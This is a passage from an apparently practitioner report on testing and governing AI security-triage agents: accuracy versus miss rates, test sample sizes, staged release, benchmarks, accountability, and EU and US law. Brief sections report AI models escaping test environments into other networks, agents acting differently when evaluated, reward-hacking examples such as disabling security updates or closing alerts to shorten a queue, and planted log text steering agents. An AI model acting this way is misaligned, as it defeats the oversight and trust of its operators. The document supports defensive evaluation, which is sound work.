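The team then gave the agents more context. Ordinary queries now fetch the investigation guide for the detection rule, the employee's details from the personnel system, and the reasons analysts gave for closing alerts from the same rule over the past 30 days. The personnel data shows, for example, whether the employee joined in the last 90 days or is about to leave. One agent looks for patterns in past cases, another investigates and gives a verdict, and a third writes the summary.

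Some of the improvement is surely real, since no model can infer that an employee is a security researcher who handles malware for work. But Elastic counts a verdict as correct when it matches the reason the analyst chose for closing the case, so the 92% measures agreement with analysts. When the figure was 60%, the analysts were ignoring the agents, so their decisions were fairly independent. By the time it reached 92%, they were reading the agents' summaries before closing cases. As Bono's phishing trial showed, a false "not malicious" verdict can lead analysts to miss attacks they would otherwise have caught. Elastic has since added a button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct in one click, which will make later figures even harder to interpret.

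The agents also learn from the analysts' past decisions, which they are instructed to treat as correct. If the team habitually closes one kind of attack as harmless, the agents may copy the mistake, which would raise the agreement rate.

Elastic sells the platform these agents run on, and its account omits the number of cases and the share of attacks missed. A company copying the design could get a better measurement by having reviewers recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's verdict.

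### Why accuracy hides missed attacks

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. It wrongly flags 70 harmless alerts and misses 10 attacks.

| | Agent flags it | Agent closes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless alert | 70 | 910 | 980 |

The agent is right about 920 of the 1,000 alerts, so it is 92% accurate, yet it misses half the attacks. An agent that closed every alert would be 98% accurate and miss all of them. Checking how many closed alerts were harmless doesn't reveal the problem either, because 910 of the 920 closed alerts were, or 98.9%.

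A company should therefore report the miss rate (here 50%) alongside the number of false alarms and the share of alerts that go to people, because each can look good alone. For example, an agent that flags everything never misses an attack but saves no work.

The experiment by Tsegai and colleagues found almost the same accuracy as in this invented case. The published figures imply that the best of the five designs was 92.6% accurate, with about one false alarm, but it missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The other four missed more, up to 70.2%. Asking an agent to review its own work didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

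Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system that needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. The system missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents an alert, compared with 2 cents for the best ordinary design. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system. It raised a few more false alarms but processed less than a fifth as much text. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by changing how one agent gathers and records evidence.

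These results may not transfer well to other attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule raised a harmless alert in the sample. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, a better result than the new system's. Nobody could have known this without seeing the correct answers, and harmless web errors are common on most company networks. Still, a low miss rate on this sample is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a stolen login session.

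### How many attacks a test needs

If an agent's true miss rate were 5%, it would have a 95% chance of catching any one attack, and the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An agent that catches 59 out of 59 therefore gives the company 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. To rule out a miss rate *m* at this confidence, the test needs *n* attacks without a miss, where

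(1 − *m*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05.

If 2% of alerts are real attacks, as in the example, the company would have to go through about 2,950 alerts to find 59 real attacks.

| Miss rate to rule out | Attacks needed, with no misses | Alerts needed if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |

If the agent misses one attack, the test needs 93 attacks instead of 59. Real attacks may also make up less than 2% of alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research in which false positives approached 99% of alerts, and at that rate finding 59 attacks takes about 5,900 alerts. Someone also has to check whether each alert is a real attack. Even at 2%, checking 2,950 alerts for ten minutes each would take about 490 hours, so simulating attacks is usually less work than waiting for them.

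Many published results rest on much smaller samples. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect scores for a triage agent on six alerts. The published rates imply that four of the six were attacks. The agent caught all four, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. Tsegai and colleagues also tried their system on a second recorded scenario, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts, so its true miss rate there could be as high as 22%.

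The calculation assumes that the test attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the company will face. Fifty-nine copies of the same password-guessing attack would mostly show that the agent can recognize that attack.

An experiment in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) shows what repeating an investigation can and can't measure. It paired a vague, invented alert that read "Suspicious behaviour" with 30 minutes of web-server logs. One set of logs came from an attack and the other from a quiet period. Four small models each investigated both sets 100 times.

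In the investigation workflow, the model chose from a list of prepared searches and could add one of its own and a keyword search. An ordinary program ran the searches, and another model call summarized the results. A final call then returned a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or requested one more round. For comparison, the researchers asked each model for a verdict based only on the alert and an overview of the network logs.

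| Model | Attack called malicious, without the workflow | Attack called malicious, with it | Quiet period called benign, without the workflow | Quiet period called benign, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

Without the workflow, Claude and GPT-5-mini almost always answered "uncertain" about the attack, which would have sent it to a person, so the zeros in the first column are less serious than they look. Gemma, however, called the attack benign every time, and Qwen did so in 35% of runs. With the workflow, no model wrongly called it benign in more than 4% of runs. GPT-5-mini made no false statement about either set, but it answered "uncertain" about the quiet period in all 100 runs. If the company sent every uncertain case to an analyst,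 this agent would save no investigations.

The 100 runs show how consistently each model handled one attack, but not how well it would handle others. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single scenario and an imagined alert. Repeated runs are still useful because they can reveal occasional failures. If an agent fails a particular case one time in five, it has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but ten runs have an 89% chance of showing at least one failure.

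### From replay to limited release

No single kind of test covers everything, so it makes sense to test in several stages and fix the problems found in each one before starting the next.

| Stage | With the travel alert | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past cases | The agent investigates last year's travel alerts | Attacks that the analysts also missed |
| Run fixed cases with known answers | The agent gets the six cases in the earlier table, with prepared tool results | Faults in the real connectors |
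| Simulate attacks | A tester logs in to a test account from a server in Singapore | The clutter of ordinary working life |
| Run beside analysts without acting | The agent gives a verdict that the analysts can't see | The effects of its actions, and attacks both it and the analysts miss |
| Release in a limited form | The agent may end sessions for one department | Rare attacks |

Replaying old cases means the company doesn't have to write new ones, but old tickets contain the analysts' conclusions. An agent with access to the ticketing system could find the answer there, so the company has to hide everything written after the alert. It also has to recreate what the tools would have returned at the time. For example, the identity system may now list the intruder's device as blocked, which would reveal the answer.

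Fixed cases allow fair comparisons between versions of an agent, provided the test itself works. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) warns that scoring scripts can misread verdicts when they search for them in free-form text. Requiring the agent to put its verdict in a separate field avoids most of this problem. Elastic found another problem when it used two sets of tests that needed different alerts in the system. Mixing them makes the answer keys wrong without producing an error message, so the test program now shows the alert counts and waits for approval before it starts.

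Corelight learned the limits of prepared data at Black Hat, a security conference where it helps monitor the network. An engineer there had built an AI assistant on demonstration logs, which didn't prepare it well for a network where students carry out attacks in class. Corelight calls a real but expected attack a "Black Hat positive". To recognize one, the assistant needs to know what is happening in each room. If most of a classroom contacts the same suspicious address at once, it is probably an exercise, but a person should check a single machine that behaves differently. In an ordinary company, the assistant might need to know which VPN addresses employees use and when the payroll runs.

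At Black Hat, one of the team's own wireless access points once contacted an address on a threat list. Most companies would investigate that immediately, but this alert waited in a queue with many others that also looked real. The cause was a routing bug. Demonstration logs wouldn't have shown how long an important alert can wait when the other alerts look suspicious too.

The engineer concluded that the team needed both live data and data with known answers. Known answers show whether the system is improving, but a team that relies on them alone ends up optimizing for a game. Live data exposes the system to missing logs and odd vendor behavior, but often has no clear answer to check results against. In February 2026, Corelight had 35 people work through an exercise with known answers, using the assistant, direct searches in Splunk or both. A button showed the exact search behind each of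 the assistant's answers, and the recorded sessions led to two new versions of the assistant's search code. At an earlier meetup, one participant ran eight sessions at once and used up the billing allowance in 10 to 15 minutes. A SOC should also test whether its own allowance could run out this way, because a real attack may set off hundreds of alerts when the SOC most needs the agent. Corelight cautions that all this comes from one team in unusual conditions.

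Simulated attacks need an environment the agent can't leave. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's live network.

ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may change their behavior when being evaluated. Some test attacks should therefore arrive through the normal queue at ordinary times, and the agent should see nothing that marks them as tests.

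While the agent runs alongside analysts, it should have read-only credentials. When the agent and an analyst disagree, someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the agent should settle the case. That person should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same attack.

For the limited release, ASD's ACSC recommends expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and withdrawing them after failures. The company should set the conditions in advance, such as no missed attacks in 59 simulations and no more than two wrongly ended sessions a week. Otherwise a team that has spent months building the agent may explain away a bad result.

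### What public benchmarks offer

Public benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but scores vary widely with the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) uses a public Splunk exercise in which agents answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), models must find the malicious events in 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records, with no questions or hints. *ExCyTIn-Bench* uses questions about simulated attacks in a Microsoft Azure environment. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) includes a smaller test of sorting real alerts from false ones.

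| Benchmark | Best published result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk exercise, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points | The answers have been public for years |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 found 3.8% of malicious events | No alert tells the agent where to start |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A score of 0.606 out of 1 | It covers one vendor's cloud |
| Alert sorting, March 2026 | GPT-5 was nearly perfect at spotting false positives | It has 135 alerts, of which 55 are real attacks |

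The gap between 93.9% and 3.8% comes largely from how much help the agents got. In the Splunk exercise, each question directs the agent to something specific, and for 23 of the 31 questions the researchers also supplied answers to earlier ones. A triage agent's task falls between these two, because the agent starts with an alert but has to decide what to look for. Simbian, the security vendor behind the Windows benchmark, has also published a success rate of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to MSSP Alert. That figure evidently measures something different from the 3.8%, so the two aren't comparable.

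Some models may also remember the Splunk answers from their training. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions and no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 92.1% to 18.4%, which suggests that its high score came more from investigation. A company's private cases avoid this problem as long as nobody publishes them. Corelight took a similar approach, using 44 questions about a simulated attack and data that had never been online.

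These scores are also out of date. The best ExCyTIn-Bench result in PaperNotes came from Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the four covers GPT-6. Cisco's newer benchmark, Sec-ACE, does cover it. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports that GPT-6 did better at attacking while other models did better at investigating and repairing, so a company shouldn't assume that the best model for attacking is also the best for its SOC.

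None of these benchmarks covers a particular company's combination of tools, its VPN addresses, its identity system's quirks or its rules about whose account an agent may disable. *DiagChain* (2026) notes that benchmarks are starting to examine how agents investigate but still mainly score answers and reports. Microsoft lists benchmarks based on each customer's own threats as "coming soon". Until such tests exist, a company can use public scores to shortlist models, then test those models on its own cases.

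### When to test again

A test result applies to the tested version of the agent, and that version can change without anybody at the company touching it. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the Splunk exercise twice in the summer of 2026, under the same model name both times. It scored 91.4% the first time and 78.8% the second. OpenAI had verified the researchers' account between the two runs, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the drop, because the provider's systems may also have changed.

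| What changed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model's version or the account's access level | The agent reads the same evidence differently or refuses a step |
| The prompt | A fix for one kind of alert makes another worse |
| A vendor's description of its tool | The agent chooses the wrong tool or fills in a field incorrectly |
| A vendor's log format | Searches that used to work find nothing, and the agent closes real attacks |
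| The agent's permissions | A mistake or planted text can now do more harm |
| The past cases or feedback the agent reads | The agent learns the analysts' mistakes |

Any of these changes should trigger a new run of the fixed cases. Running 60 cases ten times each would cost about $65 at the 11 cents an alert that Tsegai and colleagues paid, so there is little reason to run only the cases a change seems likely to affect. A new permission also needs new cases that try to misuse it.

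The company controls its own prompts and permissions, but it may not hear about a vendor's changes. The agent's program can save a copy of every tool description and alert somebody when one changes. A changed log format is harder to notice, because a search for a renamed field may return an empty result without an error. To catch this, the company can create a harmless test login every day and have an ordinary program check that the agent's usual searches find it. If they don't, the agent should stop closing alerts until somebody finds out why.

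Agents that learn from their own work keep changing. Corelight describes a pattern in which such an agent works well at first, then starts failing silently about two weeks later because nobody was watching what it learned. One engineer's remedy is to freeze a version that works and have a person review each proposed change. The engineer also gets a warning when the agent's behavior moves more than 20% from a rolling baseline. But a rolling baseline moves with the agent, so a slow decline may never trigger the warning. Comparing the agent with the frozen version as well would catch this.

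The company needs a fallback in case a new version fails. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions that are known to work, but a model provider may have withdrawn the old model, and a vendor is unlikely to restore an old log format for one customer. The company should therefore also be prepared to run without the agent, which means keeping enough analysts who can still handle the alerts themselves.

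## Who answers for the agent's actions

A company that has kept enough analysts to run without its agent still needs someone with the authority to switch the agent off. It also has to decide in advance who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, because several people contribute to anything the agent does and each can blame another.

It helps to separate four responsibilities. The builder chooses the model, writes the instructions, connects the tools and decides whether the agent has passed its tests. The operator runs the agent daily and responds when a vendor changes something. The approver approves individual actions or signs the rule that lets the agent take them without approval each time. The fourth responsibility is bearing the loss from a mistake, which can fall on people who had no part in the other three.

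### Two mistakes compared

| | The agent disables the account of an employee who never left Lyon | The agent closes the alert while an intruder is logged in |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Did the program give the model the list of VPN addresses? | Did the program treat an empty EDR search as a sign of innocence? |
| Operating | Did anyone act on earlier wrongful lockouts? | Did anyone recheck a sample of closed alerts? |
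| Approving | The analyst who clicked "Approve", or whoever exempted the action from approval | Usually whoever allowed the agent to close alerts alone |
| Loss | The employee, everyone whose pay is late, and the company | The company, and anyone whose data the intruder copies |

If the analyst's screen showed only a confidence score and forty more requests were waiting, the person who designed the screen and the manager who set the staffing share responsibility with her for the lockout. The company will still be tempted to blame her, because the trace contains her click. Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that analysts may also feel less accountable for a decision they share with a model.

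When an agent misses an attack by closing a real alert, there may be no human approval of that closure to investigate. The approval that mattered came months earlier, when somebody let the agent close impossible-travel alerts without human review. If the agent closes 200 of these alerts a day, it will have closed 18,000 under that approval after 90 days. A company that can't name the person who gave the approval has a serious gap in accountability, even if it has good traces of what the agent did.

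The people who bear the loss should have some say in the agent's limits. The finance department, for example, knows which accounts the payroll run depends on and could add them to the list of accounts the agent may never disable.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a guide for security leaders, recommends that accountability for outcomes stay with "the human cyber defender". The guide uses "cyber defenders" for chief information security officers and other senior leaders. These leaders control the budget, the staffing and the agent's permissions, so they are better placed than the analyst on shift to answer for how the whole arrangement works.

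### The Five Eyes guidance as a whole

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* counts unclear accountability as a security risk in its own right. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on May 1 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and their Five Eyes partners. It is voluntary advice for organizations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups, which the table applies to a SOC.

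| Risk group | What can go wrong | In a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An agent that only needs to end sessions can also disable administrators |
| Design and configuration | Someone connects an unchecked component or sets permissions badly | A new connector arrives with write access that nobody reviewed |
| Behavior | An agent reaches its goal in a harmful way | An agent told to shorten the queue closes alerts it should investigate |
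| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread each other's errors | An acting agent accepts a device name that the reading agent invented |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Each team's log covers only its own part of the task |

The agencies illustrate behavior risk with an agent that has to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. In their example of structural risk, agents keep handing an unclear task to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some then invent results, which others accept as true. The procurement scenario illustrates privilege risk, because an attacker inherits an agent's excessive access through a minor tool. The scenario with fragmented logs illustrates accountability risk.

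ASD's ACSC and its partners advise companies to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and to clearly assign responsibility for errors. The agencies don't say who the owner should be or how to divide responsibility among builders, operators and suppliers. A company could nominally follow the advice by writing "the SOC owns the agent", which would leave most of the questions about the two mistakes unanswered.

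The guidance also divides its practical advice by audience, and this division shows how much a company takes on when it builds.

| Stage | Main audience | Who does the work for a bought agent | Who does it for an in-house agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | The vendor | The company |
| Development | Developers and vendors | The vendor | The company, apart from the model and purchased tools |
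| Deployment | Vendors and operators | The vendor and the company | The company |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | The vendor and the company | The company |

A company that builds and runs its own agent has the duties of both developer and operator. It has suppliers for the model and the tools but none for the whole agent, so no outside firm has to fix the agent's instructions, warn other customers about a fault or explain why the combination of model and tools failed.

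A company that only rents a model through an API may be unable to do some of the developer's work, such as training the agent on examples of attacks, which the agencies recommend. It can instead test the agent with those attacks and restrict what the agent may do if it fails.

The Australian guide for defenders lists questions for AI vendors, including who is accountable when the AI makes an error and how customers can disable it. A reviewer could ask the company's own builders the same questions. The company shouldn't accept "We'd work it out at the time" as an answer from either vendors or its own staff.

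### Low-risk tasks or a force multiplier?

Under the May guidance, organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of ASD's ACSC, said agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". Read strictly, the May guidance would rule out much of what defenders want from agents. Even a triage agent that changes nothing reads employees' locations and phone numbers, so its work would not count as non-sensitive.

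The July statement was also a warning, issued after a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their intended environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The Directorate still encouraged organizations to adopt AI for security, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and giving an agent more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. It evidently saw no conflict with the May guidance, since it referred readers there for details.

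Parts of the May guidance support this more gradual reading. It recommends deploying agents in phases with increasing access, and requiring human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. Those recommendations would have little purpose if agents never did anything risky. CISA's summary of the guidance mentions limits on broad or unrestricted access but leaves out the restriction to low-risk tasks.

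A company can therefore reasonably treat "low-risk and non-sensitive" as the starting point and require a named person to justify each step beyond it. The agencies don't define how much confidence is enough for the next step. The Directorate's guide for defenders comes closest by limiting autonomous actions to ones that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Ending the Singapore session fits that description. Closing the alert also fits the wording, because an analyst can reopen it, but reopening it may not undo the consequences of closing it. A company should therefore count an action as reversible only if it can undo the consequences too.

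Any such approval should have an expiry date. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports a warning from the Five Eyes agencies that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". If that is right, a yearly review of the agent's permissions would be too slow, and a quarterly one seems a sensible minimum.

### When the security team reviews its own agent

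In most companies, a department that wants a risky new system has to convince the security team. With an in-house security agent, the security team builds the system, monitors it and is its main user. Its members want the agent to succeed because it reduces their workload, and they may have spent months on it. They also share the assumptions behind its design. If they all believe that the EDR returns current data, nobody will test what happens when the data is an hour old.

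The Fortune 500 security chief in Asplund's interview says the company reviews its own agents as it reviews purchased software. Where possible, it also tests them away from production systems and subjects them to penetration tests and prompt injection. But the chief doesn't say who reviews agents that the security team itself submits. The chief is fairly relaxed about data exposure because the agents operate inside the security team and are "very controlled and restricted". An outside reviewer would want evidence of those restrictions, especially since a SOC agent reads text that attackers write.

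A reviewer who doesn't report to the SOC manager should approve the agent's release and any increase in its powers. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged systems. A company too small for a separate review team could pay a testing firm for a few days or trade reviews with a similar company.

Internal auditors can check whether the company follows its own rules. They can choose which closed alerts to review, so that the SOC can't pick only cases that make it look good. They can also compare the agent's actual permissions with its entry in the register.

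The team that runs the identity system, rather than the agent's builders, could issue and revoke the agent's credentials and control its shutdown. The builders then couldn't quietly give the agent more access to meet a deadline. This will sometimes delay an urgent fix, so the company needs an on-call contact in the identity team.

Outsiders may not understand security investigations well enough to judge the agent. Some experts consider auditing AI no different from auditing other software, but one quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Need Security Training* disagrees and says that many people don't yet know which extra checks AI needs. An auditor using a standard software checklist could approve an agent that dismisses attacks whenever a search returns nothing.

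A reviewer with less expertise than the builders can still be worth having if they make different mistakes. Suppose the builders find 70 of every 100 serious flaws in their agent. A colleague who shares all their assumptions would find none of the remaining 30. An outsider who finds 40% of those 30 would leave 18, and a more skilled outsider who finds 70% would leave 9. The benefit will be smaller if the flaws the builders miss are also the hardest for others to find.

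Much of the review doesn't need a SOC analyst's expertise. An auditor can ask to see the agent try to disable an administrator's account, time how long it takes to stop the agent, and check who signed the rule on closing alerts. For questions that do need expertise, such as whether a closed case was really harmless, the auditor can choose the cases and an outside investigator can judge them.

### The EU AI Act

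The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company that builds a security agent for its own SOC is both provider and deployer. The supplier of a general-purpose model has separate duties, which include documenting the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. Some open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty.

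Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. An ordinary triage agent probably isn't one, but its purpose matters a good deal.

| Possible reason to classify an agent as high-risk | The travel agent | A case that comes closer |
|---|---|---|
| It is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine | No | An agent built into the machine's safety controls |
| It is a safety component of critical infrastructure | Probably not | An agent that also controls equipment at a water plant |
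| It monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behavior | Probably not, because it looks for intruders | An insider-risk agent that scores employees |

Recital 55 of the Act, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure. The employment category is more likely to apply. If managers start using the travel agent's records to check when people begin work, that new purpose could make the agent high-risk. The Act exempts some uses on its high-risk list when they pose no significant risk, but never when the system profiles people. A company should therefore write down the agent's intended purpose and forbid its use in appraisals.

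The EU AI Act requires risk management, logs, human oversight and reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including worker monitoring and critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

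A smaller duty applies regardless of risk category. Since August 2026, a provider has had to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the agent messages the employee in Lyon to ask about the Singapore login, the message should identify its sender as an AI agent.

### Security and data protection law in Europe

Other European laws affect a security agent sooner, because they apply whether or not the agent is high-risk. The NIS2 directive, which takes effect through each country's national law, mostly covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 20 requires management bodies to approve and oversee security measures and allows them to be held liable if the organization breaks the rules on those measures, so a board can't leave the whole matter to the SOC.

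NIS2 requires security measures for an organization's relationships with its direct suppliers and for the systems it develops and maintains. An in-house agent needs both kinds of measures because the company assembles it from purchased parts.

Financial firms in the EU mainly follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA distinguishes suppliers from internal systems in much more detail.

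| Subject | Outside supplier, such as the model's provider | Agent that the firm built |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Must cover matters such as data locations, help with incidents and termination | None, so the firm needs internal rules instead |
| Records | An entry in the register of supplier contracts | An entry in the inventory of the firm's systems |
| Checks | Audit and inspection rights if the service supports a critical or important function | Testing by independent people, who may be employees |
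| Changes | Contract terms and notice from the supplier | A change process in which the approver is independent of the people who request and make the change |
| Ending the service | An exit plan if the function is critical or important | A way to continue without the agent |
| Final responsibility | The firm | The firm |

An agent from a sister company in the same group counts as a supplier's service under DORA, so the firm can't treat it as internal. DORA also requires most financial firms, apart from the smallest, to separate risk management, control and internal audit, and to use auditors who understand technology risk. Other companies could adopt the same separation, since they have the same reasons to separate the people who build an agent from those who approve it.

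Data protection law applies because the agent reads information about identifiable employees. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and it remains responsible when a model provider processes the data for it. The GDPR recognizes network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. Under that standard, it is easy to justify looking up the device behind one suspicious login, but much harder to justify reading the employee's private messages to see whether they mentioned a trip.

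Systematic monitoring of staff will often require a data protection impact assessment before the agent goes live. This is a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. National employment law may impose further requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An hour-long lockout probably doesn't qualify, but a dismissal would. Adding a human reviewer may not be enough to avoid the rule. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employer that dismissed someone mainly because of an agent's verdict could face a similar argument, particularly if the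 trace showed that the reviewer spent 14 seconds on the case.

Each law has its own deadline for reporting an incident.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | A significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that |
| DORA | A major technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware, an update 72 hours later, and a final report within a further month |
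| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |

Under all of these laws, an incident can be reportable even if no attacker caused it. An agent that mistakenly locks a hospital's nurses out of patient records could therefore cause a reportable incident, although a single lockout in Lyon would almost certainly fall below the reporting thresholds.

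When the agent misses an attack, it is harder to determine when the company became aware of it. Suppose the agent reads evidence of an intrusion on March 3 and closes the alert, and a reviewer reopens it on March 20. The company can argue that it became aware on March 20, when a person recognized the attack. A regulator might reply that the company had the evidence for 17 days and chose to have a program judge it. The three laws don't settle whether a company becomes aware when its agent reads the evidence, so it is safer to record both dates and start the reporting process as soon as a reviewer suspects an attack.

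### NIST's guidance and US disclosure rules

The United States has no general federal law on who is responsible for a company's own AI agent. But Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An attack that the agent missed could be material, but a single lockout wouldn't be.

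Most of the federal material on agents is voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. It now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier documents used "AI", because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to change the term. The new term doesn't limit the guidance to extraordinarily capable systems.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the project closest to a checklist for an in-house agent. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's large security catalog for a particular use. NIST proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. As of October 20, 2026, both were still proposals, and the only outline available for download covered predictive AI. A second draft, released on November 9, classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them (NIST, 2026). It is open for comment until December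 18 and could at least help a company and its suppliers use common terms for attacks. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes earlier sessions in which NIST's AI center planned to collect evidence from finance, health care and education about difficulties deploying agents.

The most useful document on incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but note that it may also apply to those that deploy them. They define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the operator's limits or security measures.

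| What happened | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent disables the account without the required approval, and nobody told it to | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The agent tries to disable an administrator's account and the gateway refuses | Probably a near-miss |
| Text planted in a log leads the agent to disable the account | No, because the agencies count the attacker's text as an instruction |
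| The agent misreads the EDR and an analyst approves the lockout | No, because the agent stayed within its limits |
| The agent misreads the evidence and closes a real attack, as its rules allow | No, for the same reason |

The agencies' definition suits their concern with agents that escape control. A SOC that used only this definition would leave out the mistake practitioners fear most, a wrong judgment that breaks no rule, so it should record those too. The practices are still useful to a SOC and include severity scores, drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, mechanisms to stop an agent quickly, and partnerships with independent external auditors.

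*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on technology risk in general, explains how risks recorded by technical teams should feed into the risk profile that senior leaders use for the whole enterprise. The agent's entry might read "closes about 200 alerts a day without review, with an estimated miss rate of up to 5%". Executives can then accept that risk, pay for more reviewers or withdraw the agent's permission to close alerts without review. If the entry stays in the SOC's own files, the SOC has in effect accepted the risk for everyone.

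### What suppliers will pay for

When a company loses money through its agent, its software contracts usually limit what it can recover from suppliers. Standard terms tend to cap a supplier's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a twelve-month cap in their standard business terms, although a large customer may negotiate something better.

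If a company pays $60,000 a year for its model and loses $3 million in an attack that the agent dismissed, a cap of that kind would limit its claim against the provider to $60,000, or 2% of the loss. The company would probably recover nothing, because it would first have to show that the provider broke the contract. Model providers generally warn that output may be wrong and leave customers to check it, so a bad verdict alone is unlikely to be a breach. Some suppliers promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but those promises don't cover a missed attack.

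The tool vendors have an even simpler defense. The identity system disabled the account because the request carried a valid credential, and the EDR returned an accurate result that the agent misread. A vendor might be at fault if its product returned false data or accepted a revoked key, but the company would need good traces to prove it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't cover the company's own losses. It applies to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but it compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. The company should therefore assume it will bear nearly all of the loss itself. It should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers harm from software the company built. It should also negotiate with suppliers for what they can realistically provide, such as notice of model changes, usable logs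 and quick help during an incident.

### A workable allocation of duties

The table gives one possible allocation. The company should replace each role with a person's name and add a deputy.

| Duty | Who holds it | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | An executive outside the security team | Refuse a release and renew or withdraw the agent's powers each quarter |
| Build the agent | Lead engineer | Produce test results for the current version |
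| Operate the agent | SOC manager | Keep the register current, and staff both the review queue and the fallback |
| Control credentials | Head of the identity team | Revoke the agent's access in every product |
| Approve single actions | Analyst on shift | Open the original evidence and refuse without asking anyone |
| Protect critical accounts | Heads of finance and other affected departments | Add accounts to the list that the agent can't disable |
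| Review independently | Internal audit, with an outside investigator | Choose closed alerts to recheck and report directly to the executive |
| Stop the agent | Any analyst on shift, or the identity team's on-call engineer | Stop it at once, without permission |
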